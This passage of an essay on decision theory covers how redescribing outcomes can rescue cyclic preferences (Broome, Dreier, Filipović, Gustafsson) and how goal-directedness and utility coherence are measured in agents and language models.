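This seems a fair description of what she cares about. But the same move can excuse anything. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares two people with cyclic preferences. The first is Maurice, an example of Broome's. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone to the mountains. If we count staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being a coward as two outcomes, his ranking is no longer cyclic:

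home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home as a coward.

The second person, Herb, invests in shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we treat "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as two outcomes, we can put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom, and his cycle disappears as well. We can do the same for every cycle, so without limits on redescription, no set of preferences violates transitivity.

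Broome argues that we should treat two outcomes as different only when the difference could give someone a good reason to prefer one of them. Maurice may count cowardice, because it can make staying at home worse. Herb may not count which other company's shares were on offer, because that doesn't affect the return on Fiat. Fairness presumably gives the parent a reason to prefer a toss, but it wouldn't justify a preference for tosses on Tuesdays.

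Applying this limit requires us to judge whether individual preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that a set of preferences can be irrational because it is inconsistent, but that preferring one thing to another is never irrational in itself. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because if rationality never requires us to be indifferent between two outcomes, we can always redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences are consistent.

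Filipović objects that we often can't apply Broome's limit without already knowing the answer. Suppose Maurice has another reason for preferring mountaineering to staying at home. At home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see some. To decide whether "home, feeling silly" is a separate outcome, we have to know whether the feeling makes staying at home worse in a way that he may reasonably care about, which is what the limit was supposed to help us decide. If we allow the feeling to count, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of Fiat shouldn't count too.

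In 1996, James Dreier proposed a limit based on what the agent cares about rather than what it is reasonable to care about. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how those two options are related. If he does, he should also have views about pairs of options that nobody could offer him. For example, he should think that staying at home when the alternative was Rome is better than mountaineering. In that case, the finer description is correct and he is consistent. If he never noticed the cycle, or doesn't care how the options are related, his preferences are inconsistent.

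Under Dreier's limit, an agent can't escape a charge of inconsistency by drawing a distinction that means nothing to him. The limit is more lenient than Broome's, because Herb passes if he sincerely hates owning Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. But he then has to give up the claim that he wants only the highest return. The limit is also hard to apply, because we have to take Maurice's word for what he prefers. Nobody can observe a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative was Rome", because once mountaineering is an option, Rome is no longer the only alternative to staying at home.

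Gustafsson sides with Broome and shows how the limit can make such preferences testable. If Maurice's concern is cowardice, then "home when the alternative is Rome" can be described as "home without being a coward", and someone could face a choice between that and mountaineering. Suppose Maurice has just spent a month in the mountains, so nobody could call him a coward for staying at home. Preferring to stay at home now would support his explanation. If he still prefers mountaineering, his explanation was wrong, and someone could exploit him with a money pump built from these options.

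Filipović would rather stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity isn't required everywhere. It would apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This keeps the requirement strict where it applies, but we still need a way to tell which choices it covers, and finding one is likely to raise the same question about which differences matter.

### Making it a matter of degree

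We can ask how much a utility function helps us compared with some other description, instead of limiting what utility may depend on. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, a system seems goal-directed to us when treating it as an expected-utility maximiser is our best way of predicting it. One of the two ways the reply suggests to judge this is by the time and effort a prediction takes, which favours the intentional stance towards a chess program.

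The other is the length of the shortest computer program that makes the predictions. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is very short. A program that models the world, lists the robot's possible movements, and selects the one to which U assigns 1 would be much longer, and its predictions would be no better. So the robot maximises U, but describing it that way is a waste of effort. The choice of programming language affects the lengths, but switching languages can change the comparison by no more than a fixed amount. (For something as simple as the robot, that fixed amount could be larger than the difference we are trying to measure.)

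Shah replied that many people can best predict a laptop by treating it as wanting something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This objection works against the first measure, which depends on how much the observer knows. An engineer and someone who knows little about computers will disagree about the same laptop. The objection works less well against the second measure, because the shortest program is the same for every observer.

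*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* measures how goal-directed a behaviour is by comparing two processes that might have produced it. The first is picking a behaviour at random. The second is picking a reward at random and then choosing a behaviour that is nearly the best for getting it. The score is the behaviour's probability under the second process divided by its probability under the first.

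For example, suppose a robot lives on three squares in a row. On an end square it can stay or move to the middle, and on the middle square it can move left, stay or move right. A rule specifies one choice for each square, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible rules. If we pick a rule at random, each has a probability of 1/12. Now suppose we put a prize on one of the squares at random, and the robot gets the prize for every moment it spends there. For each position of the prize, exactly one rule is best, which is to go to the prize and stay there. Each of these three rules has a probability of 1/3.

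The rule "move right, then stay at the right-hand end" therefore scores (1/3) ÷ (1/12) = 4. If we thought the two stories equally likely beforehand, we should now give the story with the prize a probability of 4/5. A robot that keeps moving back and forth between the middle and the right-hand square scores 0, because that is never the best way to get a prize on one square. Shah's function would fit this robot too, but the measure excludes that function by allowing only rewards for being on a square.

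The researchers, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, couldn't calculate such probabilities directly in larger cases, so they trained a program to estimate them. They generated 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them, they worked out the best behaviour for a randomly chosen reward, and in the other half they chose the behaviour at random. The most useful clue to which was which was whether the behaviour ever left the agent repeating the same state. Behaviour chosen for a reward did this less often, and tended to pass through states from which the agent could reach more other states.

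A high score on any of these measures supports the utility function only together with an assumption about how the agent chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common one, Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. The mouse that turned towards the cheese 80% of the time fits this model if cheese has a utility of 1, no cheese has a utility of 0 and β is about 1.39, since e^1.39 is about 4 and 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. But it fits equally well if cheese has a utility of −1 and β is about −1.39, which would mean that the mouse dislikes cheese and usually chooses the option it likes less.

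No observation of the mouse's turns could separate the two accounts, because they give every turn the same probability. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. We reject the account in which the mouse hates cheese because we assume that animals don't systematically defeat their own aims. That assumption is reasonable for a mouse, since evolution would have removed animals that did, but it doesn't come from the data.

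### Language models

Xu and Rivera also tried their approach on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They trained copies of it further on mathematics problems, some with a signal from every token and others with a signal from only one randomly chosen token in each sequence. They thought the second kind of training was more likely to produce goal-directedness, because they saw it as similar to a reward that an agent gets in only a few places.

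They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of copy apart from activity inside the model. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, with over 70% accuracy for those trained on every token. It placed copies trained on ten tokens per sequence between the other two groups. So the two kinds of training leave different traces. But this doesn't show that the traces have anything to do with goals, because the researchers never tested whether the copies trained on one token were better at pursuing anything.

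A more direct test is to ask a model to choose between described outcomes and see whether a utility function fits its answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and reported that language models' stated choices were highly consistent, and more so in larger models. This result isn't trivial, because the function must give each outcome a single number, whatever the outcome is paired with. With 100 outcomes, 100 numbers have to account for the choices in all 4,950 pairs. Shah's trick doesn't work here, because it would need a separate number for every question.

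A utility function can fit a model's choices well even if the choices don't depend on the outcomes. Suppose a model always chooses whichever outcome comes first in the question. If we ask each question in both orders and average the answers, the model appears to be indifferent between all the outcomes, and a function that gives them all the same number fits perfectly. The capuchin that always reached to the same side posed a similar problem. To rule out this kind of explanation, we have to look at the answers before averaging them.

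The wording of the outcomes matters too. Suppose a model prefers "600 of 1,000 patients survive" to a given sum of money for a hospital, but prefers the money to "400 of 1,000 patients die". We could still fit a utility function by treating the two sentences about patients as different outcomes, but it would then describe the model's reactions to sentences. If we want a function that ranks what the sentences describe, Broome's limit rules this out, because both describe the same result and it cannot be rational to prefer one to the other. We should therefore fit the function to answers in one wording and test its predictions in another. If the predictions hold, we have some evidence that the model ranks outcomes, at least in what it says. To find out whether it also acts on that ranking, we would have to observe what it does in a task.
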